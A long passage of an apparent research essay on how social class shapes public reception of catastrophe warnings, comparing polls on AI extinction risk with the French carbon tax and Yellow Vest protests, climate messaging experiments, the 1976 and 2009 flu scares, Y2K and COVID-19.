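Polls that ask directly about the end of humanity are harder to divide by class, because published accounts have concentrated on party and ideology. Even so, national totals set some limits. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a Turkish news report on the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, notes that only 2% of its 1,202 respondents gave no opinion on whether AI could threaten human survival. Suppose that all of them came from the poorer half of the population. Then the share of that half with no opinion would be

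2% ÷ 0.5 = 4%.

In Bourdieu's surveys, more than 40% of people with only a primary education gave no answer to some questions about remote subjects. Non-response can't have been that high here. However, Quinnipiac's 2025 poll did not offer "don't know" as an option, and if the 2026 poll did the same, many unsure people may have picked an answer to be polite. When YouGov asked about extinction that spring, it did offer "not sure", and 18% of Americans chose it, a large enough share that the rate could differ considerably between classes.

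In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 51% were not. Among all Americans, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Technology workers were not noticeably more worried than the public, but they were more likely to have a view, as 6% gave neither answer compared with 14% of all Americans. This is limited evidence about class and concern about AI, because the question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, and technology workers differ from other people in knowledge as well as income.

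In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which had 1,063 respondents, extinction came last overall and in every demographic group. This favours the abstraction view, since a theory based on leisure and schooling would predict that extinction would appeal to at least some of the more privileged groups. But extinction might have come a close last among graduates and a distant last among everyone else, and a ranking would not show that difference.

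### Trust in the makers

The trust view holds only if poorer people are more suspicious of those who make AI as well as more worried about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think they are. They argue that people the economic system works for tend to trust institutions and see AI as another part of that system, while people with a grievance against the system see AI as another thing making life harder.

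Some evidence suggests that concern about AI differs by class. In the April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, 31% of people with household incomes below $50,000 thought they could hardly ever trust information generated by AI, compared with 10% of those above $200,000. But distrusting AI's answers is different from distrusting the people behind it. When asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 5% of all Americans said yes, 37% said no and 54% didn't know enough to say.

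Other results point the opposite way. AIPI asked voters whether AI companies should set and check their own safety standards or the government should do it. Among people without degrees, 26% chose the companies and 58% chose the government, compared with 21% and 68% of people with degrees. Voters who distrust both may have picked the one they disliked less. In the British survey, CDEI found that people in lower socio-economic grades, which are based on occupation, were slightly more likely than others to agree that organisations which misuse data are held to account (46% to 43%).

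Suspicion about who will profit from AI is also common higher up the social scale. King's College London found that 65% of the British public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Employers were otherwise much more optimistic about AI than potential employees, but 58% of them expected the same.

### Which prediction does best

The abstraction view seems right that class makes little difference to concern about loss of control. But it was supposed to explain why people are unmoved, and large majorities with and without degrees said the danger was serious. The trust view is right that poorer people tend to be more worried about AI in general, but the evidence that they also believe its makers less is weak and contradictory. Distance from necessity may help explain why less educated people are more often unsure, but not why those who have an opinion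 are about as worried as graduates, or why they are more willing to ban powerful AI.

These judgements rest heavily on one American poll by a campaign group, and its sample of likely voters probably left out many of the people Bourdieu had in mind. Even within that sample, 16% of those who did not vote for Trump or Harris in 2024 were unsure about loss of control, compared with 6% of Harris voters. People who never vote may be even less sure.

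A more important gap in the evidence is whether class affects how high people rank AI among their priorities, because the complaint that the danger is remote had most support on the question of priorities. The poll Jain described covered both extinction and priorities, but The Argument reserves the full tables for paying subscribers. The tables could not settle the matter anyway, because only around 60 voters in the poll both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue, too few to divide reliably by income or education. Researchers would need a much larger sample, or would need to ask everyone to rank loss of control against a fixed list that included rent, health care and jobs.

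## How climate warnings were received across classes

Climate change offers better evidence than AI on how class affects people's priorities, because in 2018 the French government asked households to help pay to prevent a distant catastrophe. Many refused, and one protester's explanation closely resembles the complaint that AI risk is a game for the elite.

### The end of the world and the end of the month

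France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2018 it had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. *Opinions des Français sur les politiques climatiques* (Douenne and Fabre, 2019) points out that the timing was bad, because rising oil prices had made drivers notice the tax and the government had just reformed the wealth tax, which many people saw as a gift to the rich.

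On 17 November 2018, protesters began blocking roads in the yellow high-visibility vests that French drivers must keep in their cars. Fassin and Defossez's *An Improbable Movement* reports that within five days they had barricaded some 2,000 roads and roundabouts, and 280,000 people had demonstrated. That same day President Emmanuel Macron showed journalists around the newly renovated ballroom of his palace and praised his wife's choice of a €300,000 carpet. By the end of the year the government had frozen the fuel tax.

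An opinion piece in Libération (2018) quoted a protester as saying that the elites talked about the end of the world (*fin du monde*) while people like him talked about the end of the month (*fin du mois*). The end of the month is when wages run out. The writer took the protests as a sign that social crisis could destabilise civilisation even faster than global warming.

The protester may have meant that people short of money had to deal with that first, or that the people warning about the climate were making it harder for him to get through the month. He didn't say that climate change was imaginary, but it was easy to hear him as denying the danger. Levain, Persico and colleagues (2022), in *Are movements against climate-change policy anti-environmental?*, recall that several environmental organisations which supported the tax described the movement as hostile to the environment. Politicians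 who denied climate change, including Donald Trump, also welcomed the movement.

### What opponents of the tax believed

*French attitudes on climate change, carbon taxation and other climate policies* (2020) reports a survey that Douenne and Fabre ran in February and March 2019. They chose 3,002 respondents to match the French population in age, education, occupation and other traits. Of the respondents, 72% said humans were causing climate change and only 4% said it did not exist. Asked what would happen if humanity did nothing to limit it, 19% chose the most extreme answer, that humankind would disappear. Another 18% expected disastrous changes to people's way of life, and 28% expected more natural disasters. Only 11% thought the effects would be small or even beneficial.

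The same people rejected a carbon tax, even when Douenne and Fabre offered them a gentler version than the government's. The government would have spent most of the revenue on general spending. Douenne and Fabre's version would raise the tax by €50 per tonne, adding €0.13 to the price of a litre of diesel, and return all the extra revenue equally, giving each adult €110 a year. Only 10% approved, while 70% disapproved.

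For a single adult who drives a diesel car and doesn't heat her home with gas or oil, the payment would cover the tax on

110 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 846 litres of diesel.

If her car uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres, she would gain money as long as she drove less than about 14,000 kilometres a year. A nurse with a long rural commute might lose money, while a colleague who took the tram would gain the full €110.

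Douenne and Fabre estimated that 70% of households would gain from this version, but only 14% of respondents expected to. Most also thought it would hurt poorer people and do little for the environment. When asked to pick up to three problems with the policy, 47% said it would penalise rural households, 43% called it a pretext for raising taxes, and 37% thought it would not reduce pollution. Just under a third chose the cost to their own household, though others may have found that reason too selfish to admit.

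The objection was therefore only partly about who would pay. Many people also thought the money would be wasted, or that the government was using the climate as an excuse. These beliefs were mostly wrong about the tax in the survey, but the protesters had been fighting a different tax, which came with no such payment, so they had some reason to assume the next one would be no better.

Support for other climate policies varied greatly.

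| Policy | Approved |
|---|---|
| Stricter insulation standards for new buildings | 72% |
| Stricter pollution standards for new vehicles | 70% |
| Tax on aviation fuel | 70% |
| Ban on polluting vehicles in city centres | 44% |
| Higher carbon tax with the money returned to households, price rises not mentioned | 37% |
| Tax on red meat | 17% |
| Tolls for driving in cities | 14% |
| Higher carbon tax with the money returned to households, price rises stated | 10% |

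Most of the popular policies seemed to cost respondents nothing. The question about new building standards did not mention that they raise the price of new homes. A tax on aviation fuel would fall mainly on richer people, since the top tenth of earners in France flew about seven times as much as the whole bottom half. Support can drop sharply when the price is visible. In two questions about returning the money from a carbon tax, approval was 37% when people read only about the benefit and 10% when they also read what would happen to their fuel bills.

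Douenne and Fabre asked French people whether they would eat little red meat and use almost no petrol or diesel if every country took part, the richest contributed and France had greatly expanded clean transport. Of those asked, 65% said yes and 17% said no. These conditions were very different from the ones people lived under, so it is hard to say how much they would really give up for the climate. Still, the answers suggest that fairness mattered to people, and that many who opposed the tax were not indifferent to the climate.

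### Why good news about the tax did not help

Douenne and Fabre tried to correct the factual mistakes that might explain people's opposition to the tax. They told people whether a household like theirs would gain or lose, based on its size, heating and driving habits, and said that the estimate would be right in five cases out of six.

People were more likely to believe bad news about the tax than good news. Among those who had expected to gain and learned that they would probably lose, 82% came to expect a loss, but only 12% of those who had expected to lose and learned that they would probably gain came to expect a gain. The more strongly people opposed the tax, the more they tended to ignore good news about it, especially if they were better educated. Telling people that scientists agreed the tax would help the environment only raised the share who believed this from 14% to 18%.

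Douenne and Fabre had assigned some of the information at random, so they could use the few people who changed their minds to estimate how a change of belief affected support. Coming to believe they would gain made people about 40 percentage points more likely to approve the tax. The researchers calculated that 90% of people would approve if they believed that they would gain, that poorer people would benefit and that the tax would work. This figure is extrapolated from a small and perhaps unusually open-minded group, but it suggests that distrust of the policy was a bigger obstacle than indifference to the climate.

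Douenne and Fabre recommend a large information campaign about climate change because people who knew more about it supported more climate policies. That is only a correlation, and their own experiment gives reason to doubt that a government campaign would persuade people who suspect the government of looking for an excuse to tax them. The sheep farmers of Cumbria had similarly distrusted official reassurances.

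### Whether the Yellow Vests cared about the climate

Douenne and Fabre found that members of the protest movement were 21 percentage points less likely than its opponents to say that humans were causing climate change, after allowing for age, education, political leaning and other differences. Supporters who were not members were 10 points less likely than opponents to say so.

Levain and colleagues reviewed other surveys and concluded that the Yellow Vests' views on climate change were much like everyone else's. In one survey of 2,000 people in Occitanie, in southern France, 75% of the movement's supporters blamed climate change mainly on human activity, compared with 73% of the whole sample. About three-quarters of both groups thought fighting climate change should be a political priority.

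The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison groups differ. Douenne and Fabre compared supporters with opponents, while the Occitanie researchers compared supporters with the whole population, which included the supporters. According to Crédoc, a French research institute, 56% of the public supported the movement in January 2019. With that level of support, a 10-point gap between supporters and everyone else would produce a gap between supporters and the general average of only

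0.44 × 10 = 4.4 points.

The movement was also more divided over the environment than the public was. Levain and colleagues describe one group of strongly ecological supporters, who tended to be young, left-wing graduates, and another that rejected the energy transition altogether.

The Yellow Vests' priorities were closer to those suggested by the slogan about the end of the month. In a survey of 5,500 of them, recruited through Facebook, 25% named purchasing power as the most important issue for France, 24% inequality and 8% the environment. But in a 2018 national survey, 8% of the French in general also named the environment, so most of the people the protesters called comfortable evidently had other priorities too.

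When researchers asked protesters in person about the fuel tax, only 2.8% of 927 replies expressed opposition to ecology or to the environmental measure. About a fifth complained that the tax hit people who were already struggling while leaving major polluters alone. Levain and colleagues warn that some protesters may have wanted to look better, since many answered while critics were accusing the movement of not caring about the environment. But the founding petition had made a similar argument in May 2018, before the accusation arose. Its author, Priscillia Ludosky, who ran a small business in organic products, accepted the need to fight pollution but objected to making ordinary citizens pay for it. More than a million people signed the petition.

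Some protesters later joined forces with environmental campaigners. In 2019 the movement shifted to the left, lost some of its far-right leaders and repeatedly crossed paths with the climate marches. In Finistère, in Brittany, 400 Yellow Vests joined residents and young climate activists to protest against a planned gas power plant. A new slogan reversed the old contrast: "End of the world, end of the month: same fight!" The left-wing party La France Insoumise used it as its main slogan in support of the movement, so it doesn't show that most protesters saw the two causes as one. The alliance failed in some places. On one Breton beach, local Yellow Vests tried to set up a protest camp of the kind environmental activists use, but the two groups' backgrounds and methods were too different.

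### Whether climate concern belongs to an elite

The Yellow Vest movement divided France by class, though mainly by education. The polling firm Ifop (2019) found that the most educated people were unsympathetic or even hostile to it, while the least educated identified with it much more. Manual workers, lower-paid employees and the self-employed often disagree politically, but they had physically demanding jobs and fairly little education in common.

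Education also predicted concern about the climate better than income did. In Douenne and Fabre's survey, people with higher education were about 10 percentage points more likely than those with few or no qualifications to expect disastrous or cataclysmic effects, other things being equal. Income made no detectable difference. This roughly fits Bourdieu's account of schooling.

In *Green Against Greed?*, published in Sociology Lens, the sociologist Magne Flemmen reports a similar pattern in Norway and offers an explanation for it. He used 26 questions about the environment from a national survey of more than 3,400 people in 2023 and 2024. He divided privilege into economic capital, which is mostly money, and cultural capital, which includes higher education and a cultured background. People rich in cultural capital were consistently greener and were the most willing to accept higher energy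 prices, taxes on polluting goods and limits on industry. People rich in economic capital were not particularly willing to do so, although they could best afford it.

Flemmen thinks that green living is more about contrast with people at the same social level who have money instead of culture than about snobbery towards people lower down, which is a common explanation. On his account, a professor who gives up flying is partly distancing herself from the property developer with a large car and a villa in Spain. To support this, he measured people's liking for classical music, modern jazz, Moroccan food and other prestigious tastes that have little to do with the environment. These tastes accounted statistically for much of the link between class and green opinions.

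The correlation fits his theory, but it has other possible explanations. People who like jazz and Moroccan food may also have friends who talk about the climate, or live in cities where it is easy to manage without a car. Flemmen cautions against overstating this group's green commitments, because few of its members said that climate change strongly influenced their vote, even though they were the most willing to pay for the environment.

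Attitudes to environmentalism differ within the working class, according to Jean-Baptiste Comby's 2024 book *Ecolos, mais pas trop…*, which Vigour (2025) reviews in *Ecology*. Some public employees and care workers take pride in thrift as a green practice. Many skilled workers would rather have the comforts other people have. For people in the most insecure jobs, ecology is mainly a matter of telling children and neighbours how to behave. Comby found the clearest hostility slightly higher up the social scale, among craftsmen and owners of small businesses, who saw environmental policy as a threat to driving, hunting and eating meat.

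### Underestimating poorer people's concern

American evidence fits less well with the idea that climate change is an elite concern. Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2022) note that poorer Americans and members of ethnic minorities often express more concern about climate change than richer and white Americans, but that the public widely believes the opposite.

*Most Americans underestimate minorities' environmental concerns* (2018) describes an earlier survey in which Adam Pearson and colleagues questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,200 people. They asked respondents how concerned they were about the environment, how concerned they thought various groups were, and what kind of person they associated with the word "environmentalist". According to Behavioral Scientist's *Who Cares About the Environment?*, people pictured environmentalists as white, educated and middle-class. They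 underestimated how much poor and nonwhite Americans cared, and nonwhite respondents did too. For example, 54% of Latinos said they were very or extremely concerned, but only 12% of respondents thought Latinos were.

The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them can exaggerate how wrong respondents were. The first is the share of Latinos who were highly concerned, and the second is the share of respondents who gave Latinos as a group a high rating. If 54% of a group are very or extremely concerned, its median member is only just "very" concerned, so a respondent who rated the group as moderately concerned would have been off by only one step on the scale. Better evidence of the error is that respondents thought minorities cared less than white people, when minorities cared more, even after the researchers controlled for income, education, gender and political ideology.

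People may also disagree about what counts as an environmental problem. In Resources' *What Counts as an Environmental Issue*, the psychologist Neil Lewis Jr. discusses a study in which poorer and nonwhite Americans were more likely to count poverty and racism as environmental problems. Poorer people know, Lewis points out, that cheap housing tends to be closer to environmental hazards. A woman who campaigns against a waste incinerator beside her block of flats may never call herself an environmentalist, and a survey about polar ice would not measure her concern.

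The historian Ramachandra Guha and the economist Joan Martínez-Alier made a similar argument about poor countries in the 1990s. They described an "environmentalism of the poor," in which people defend forests, land and water because they depend on them, and may reject the language of richer environmentalists as a new form of colonialism. Levain and colleagues think the idea can help explain the Yellow Vests, though they acknowledge that it does not transfer easily to Western countries. In one survey of protesters, 48% said they boycotted hypermarkets. Those who described their shopping habits mentioned growing their own food far more often than buying organic.

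These habits may be good for the environment, but they don't show that people adopted them for that reason. One person may grow tomatoes to save money and another to cut emissions. If researchers count both as environmentalists, they will find plenty of environmentalists in nearly every class. The American figures are more persuasive because they record what people said they cared about.

### Which climate messages moved people

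*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of climate messages, tested what people did as well as what they said. The researchers asked experts to propose ways of changing people's minds and selected 11. They then randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

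The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. To test whether people would put in effort that actually helped the environment, they also offered a tedious task. Participants could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

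Reading something that made climate change feel closer raised belief the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Neither effect is large, though average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left limited room for improvement.

Gloomy messages, designed to provoke negative emotions, raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But people who received them then planted fewer trees than the control group, as did people who wrote a letter, read material that made climate change feel closer, or received an appeal to work together. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting in the main analysis.

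The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience rather than despaired at the gloomy messages and given up. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other approaches seemed to increase planting, including telling people about the scientific consensus, but some of the negative effects remained. The safest conclusion is that a message can be very good at getting people to share something and still fail to get them to do anything harder.

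A later comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this approach. The finding seems consistent with the reaction of Maurice, the teacher who laughed at the idea of taking shorter showers for the planet.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

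The French case shows that people can accept a danger, even expect it to end humanity, and still fight a policy meant to prevent it. Similarly, the American voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction named other issues as their priorities. In both cases, it would be a mistake to conclude that people didn't believe in the danger because they gave it low priority. Pearson's results also suggest that people who work on AI safety could misjudge how worried cleaners and bus drivers are about AI. Researchers could test this by asking graduates to guess how worried people without degrees are about losing control of AI, then comparing the guesses with the actual figures.

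The evidence for the two dangers is very different, though. Climate scientists have decades of measurements, and a farmer can see his own fields dry out. Experts still disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and the break-ins of 2026 did not noticeably hurt most people. A campaigner on AI therefore cannot assume that listeners accept the basic facts and object only to the remedy, as a French climate campaigner usually can.

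The remedies for climate change and AI risk differ even more. A carbon tax immediately raises the price of a tank of diesel, whereas AI safety rules fall first on a few large companies. A household might pay slightly more for a chatbot or wait an extra year for a new medicine. People are unlikely to protest over a delay to a medicine they have never heard of. Slowing AI down might even appeal to someone worried about paying this month's bills, if she thinks AI will take her job.

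Few people have had to weigh the costs of restricting AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they would accept slower AI development, it didn't say what that might cost them. In France, approval of a carbon tax was 27 points lower when people saw what it would do to their bills, and support for restrictions on AI could also fall if a government asked households to pay for them. Suspicion could lower support further. Some French people saw the tax as a pretext, and some Americans similarly think that large AI companies want rules only to keep out smaller competitors. The French experiment suggests that reassuring facts would do little to change their minds.

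Class may also come to matter more for AI. Education predicted concern about the climate in France and Norway, but Americans with and without degrees gave nearly the same answers about losing control of AI. Perhaps this is because worrying about AI does not yet go with a way of life, as worrying about the climate goes with cycling to work and eating less meat. If Flemmen is right about why educated people turn against displays of wealth, some of them could start avoiding chatbots to reject technology billionaires. A builder who uses a chatbot to write his invoices might then hear a warning about AI as a criticism of how he runs his business.

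## How pandemic warnings were received

Nobody can yet say how accurate the worst warnings about climate change were, because it is still under way. Pandemic warnings can often be checked within a year or two. American officials prepared in 1976 for a catastrophe that never came, the World Health Organization (WHO) raised the alarm in 2009 over a virus that proved fairly mild, and specialists warned repeatedly before 2020 of a pandemic that did arrive. These cases show how a false alarm can affect the people who raise it, and whether a danger with many precedents gets more attention than one with none.

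### The swine flu of 1976

Early in 1976 a sick army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in him and three other recruits. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, and that nobody under 50 had antibodies from an earlier infection.

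Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 study for the US health secretary, traced how the warning grew as it moved up through the government. Members of CDC's advisory committee recalled having in mind a 2% or 20% chance that the virus would spread. A repeat of 1918 also required the virus to be just as deadly, so its probability was

P(spread) × P(as deadly as in 1918, if it spread).

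If the chance of a pandemic and the chance that it would be severe were both 2%, the chance of a severe pandemic would be 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If both were 20%, it would be 4%. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a memo of a "strong possibility" of a pandemic and hinted that it could be severe. Two days after Sencer finished the memo, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would "kill one million Americans in 1976".

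Unlike AI catastrophe, this danger was easy for officials to picture. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard his father's stories of 1918 and could not forget that troops had buried the dead en masse in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Mathews gave President Ford a new book about that pandemic. Knowing about 1918 made them take the threat seriously but did not help them judge how likely it was.

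Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By the end of August, according to Gallup, 93% of Americans had heard of the programme and 53% intended to have the vaccine. More than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and mid-December, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, while others vaccinated 10% or fewer. Acceptance was lower in poor urban neighbourhoods than in the suburbs. Neustadt and Fineberg don't explain why, but they mention an undercurrent of worry about whom the vaccine would kill, including "poor or rich? black or white?"

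In October, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. The CDC explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so some would inevitably die soon after an injection. But it gave the public these figures only after the scare had begun.

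A real side effect then ended the programme. Doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the injections on 16 December. CDC's data put the risk at about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, this implies

40,000,000 ÷ 105,000 ≈ 380 cases

and about 20 deaths. Meanwhile, only one new case of swine flu with no clear link to pigs had appeared that autumn. The vaccine could not take the credit, because the virus had already failed to spread for months before the first injection.

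Neustadt and Fineberg thought the affair had little effect on the general public, though they admitted nobody had good information. It did more damage among doctors, journalists and politicians, many of whom remembered it as a "fiasco". In *Reflections*, the study's closing chapter, a television reporter recalls that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that when CDC next proposed a preventive measure, people would accuse it of crying wolf.

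Neustadt and Fineberg did not think that officials should have ignored the virus. The government could have manufactured the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone, but Sencer presented manufacture and vaccination as one urgent decision. Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted experts to state probabilities, so that others could compare the estimates and ask why they differed. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused. Loi and colleagues make the opposite complaint about AI, that numbers give guesses a false authority. But words can do this too, as when the phrase "strong possibility" concealed that most of the experts thought a pandemic unlikely.

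### The pandemic of 2009

A new flu virus spread in 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, by which time 74 countries had confirmed cases. The declaration triggered vaccine contracts that several European governments had already signed. By late April 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths. The true toll was certainly higher, because doctors do not test everyone who dies, but most people who caught the virus had only mild symptoms.

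The backlash began before the pandemic was over. In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor, tabled a motion called "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments. The report that followed, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), criticised WHO for changing its description of a pandemic shortly before declaring one. WHO's website had previously referred to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but the new description allowed a pandemic to be mild. WHO replied that the old wording had been a mistake and that its basic definition had never changed.

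Flynn also suspected that vaccine makers had influenced the decision. He did not prove it, but WHO made the suspicion hard to dispel by refusing to name the members of the emergency committee that had advised it, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. People who distrust AI companies similarly complain that those who raise the alarm may profit from it. In 2009 critics made this complaint about WHO, a public health body, so leaving industry may not put AI researchers beyond suspicion.

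WHO's flu adviser, Keiji Fukuda, argued that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine was better than a severe one with too little. This is a good reason to order vaccine while the severity is unknown, but a weaker answer to Flynn's question about why WHO had stayed at its highest alert level after the virus turned out to be milder than expected.

That June, PACE (2010) endorsed Flynn's conclusions and said that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger. Flynn had warned that a collapse of confidence in health authorities could be disastrous if the next pandemic was worse. Yet a parliamentary assembly that accuses those authorities of causing unjustified fear may itself reduce confidence in them. Flynn's report shows that politicians feared a loss of credibility, but it did not measure public trust.

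### The prevention paradox and the year 2000

When precautions prevent a disaster, the warning can look like a false alarm. People often call this the prevention paradox. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes the different problem that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose meant by the term, which is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Both problems make prevention unpopular, because few people can point to a harm they personally escaped.

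The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, shows how hard it can be to tell a successful precaution from a needless one. To save memory, many early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Specialists feared that lifts, payrolls, power stations and air traffic control would fail. Companies and governments in the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and almost nothing serious went wrong. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the spending had been necessary. Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent worldwide had been wasted.

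A quiet New Year in a country that had prepared could not settle the matter. Suppose that an observer thought it equally likely that the bug was dangerous or harmless. Suppose also that if it was dangerous, a well-prepared country had a 90% chance of avoiding serious trouble, and an unprepared one had a 10% chance. A harmless bug would cause no trouble anywhere. After seeing a prepared country come through safely, the observer should put the probability that the bug was dangerous at

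(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

This is barely lower than the 50% she started with. But if an unprepared country came through safely, the probability would fall to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

Quiggin's best evidence therefore comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country had no serious computer failures. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened with few problems.

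The Senate committee was surprised by how well other countries had done, but suggested that they had been better prepared than they seemed. Many made repairs in the last two months of 1999, when they could copy what the leading countries had learned. Others set their clocks back or switched to manual operation. Quiggin replied that if copying was so easy, Australia should have done it too. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but some countries had to do the work first for others to copy it.

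Part of the alarm about the year 2000 date change was wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Even people who had worked on the problem were surprised by how few disruptions there were, according to *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017), an account of a conference held afterwards.

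Quiggin also explains why organisations spent so much. A manager who proposed waiting to see what broke would take the blame for any failure, while one who proposed repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. AI safety campaigners are in a similar position. If governments adopt strict rules and no catastrophe follows, they can say the rules worked, and their critics can say there was never any danger.

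### The warnings before COVID-19

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of political leaders and health experts, published *A World at Risk*. The report warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, and said the world was not prepared. It described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments make an effort during an outbreak and forget about it afterwards. Expert panels had made recommendations after the 2009 pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, but governments and international bodies had carried out many of them badly or not at all.

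At the launch, the head of WHO also said that the message was not new, "but we have not been listening," according to WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019). By then, 59 countries had at least drawn up national plans for health emergencies. About three months after the launch, doctors in Wuhan, China, began treating patients with a new respiratory disease.

The board was right about the danger and the lack of preparation, but it did not say when the pandemic would come. A warning that something will happen eventually is almost impossible to refute, and a finance minister who read the board's warning in 2019 had no particular reason to act that year.

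Still, governments neglected the pandemic warning, even though it had none of the weaknesses people find in warnings about AI. Pandemics had happened before, scientists understood how they spread, and the board's leaders, a former Norwegian prime minister and the head of the Red Cross federation, had no product to sell. Governments can evidently put off preparing for a danger without thinking it fanciful, so their slowness on AI doesn't show that they consider the risk an intellectual game.

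### How people reacted when the virus arrived

Delay is especially harmful in a pandemic. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanics of pandemics* that if each infected person infects *R* others, a government that waits for *k* rounds of infection faces an outbreak about *R*ᵏ times as large. With *R* = 2, a delay of five rounds makes the outbreak 32 times as large, so the best time to act is when hardly anyone knows a person who is ill.

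Early in the pandemic, many people did not take COVID-19 seriously. *Exploring perceived risk for COVID-19 and its role in protective behavior* describes interviews with 15 people after the first wave. One of them, a 56-year-old shop worker, recalled that at first everyone "thought that pandemic was a joke". He was looking back after months of bad news and could not speak for everyone, but he described the same kind of dismissal that people who warn about AI complain of.

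Attitudes then changed within days. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, surveyed 1,591 people in the United States between 11 March, when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, and 16 March. The 375 people they questioned twice, about five days apart, gave a higher estimate of their own chance of infection the second time. Much had happened in between, including new travel restrictions and official advice to avoid large gatherings, so the study cannot show which event alarmed them.

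Participants thought the average American was more likely to catch the virus than they were. They may have been right, because the sample was unusual, with a median age of 30 and nearly two-thirds students. But age explained only 0.5% of the variation in how much safer people thought they were than others in their state. The belief mattered because people who thought they were likely to be infected were the most likely to wash their hands and stay at home, while some who saw little risk did neither.

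Similarly, far more Americans expect AI to have a large effect on society than on their own lives. If the same pattern holds, people may accept that AI is dangerous for the country but do little about it because they expect to be spared. That would be inconsistent if the danger were extinction, because nobody would survive.

People may also have taken the virus more seriously when it was close to them. *Behaviours and attitudes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey conducted through Facebook in Europe and the United States in March and April 2020, found that people in Italy, the first European country to be hit hard, saw the virus as a serious threat. This fits the idea that people react to a danger once it is close, although research on climate change has found little support for that idea. However, Italy had also imposed Europe's first national lockdown, and the order to stay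 indoors may itself have signalled to people that the threat was serious.

Even when precautions worked, people could still understand that their safety depended on them. *Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic* reports repeated surveys in Hong Kong, mostly of young, well-educated people. Between 87% and 93% of respondents thought they would probably be infected if nobody took precautions, but only 19% to 42% thought so with the existing precautions in place. Over the same surveys, however, the share who considered COVID-19 serious fell from 97% to 77%. Some of that decline was probably reasonable, because doctors were learning to treat the disease.

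### Who could stay at home

Class affected what people could do about the virus even when they agreed about the danger. An accountant could often work from home, while a supermarket cashier, a bus driver or a hospital cleaner had to go in.

The kind of contact people had at work also mattered. Contreras and colleagues distinguish repeated contacts, such as family and close colleagues, from sporadic contacts with strangers. Someone who is infectious for five days can infect at most ten people if she meets the same ten every day, but up to 50 if she meets ten different people each day. Someone who meets different people each day can also catch the virus from many more people. A cashier therefore faced a greater risk than someone who spent just as many hours with the same few colleagues, though each brief contact was less likely to pass on the infection.

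Money affected whether people could follow the advice. Contreras and colleagues note that quarantine works better when workers have paid sick leave. A warehouse worker without it might have believed scientists' warnings about the virus and still gone to work with a cough because he needed the wages. Researchers who measured how seriously people took the pandemic by whether they stayed home would have counted him, and nurses who went to work, as unconcerned.

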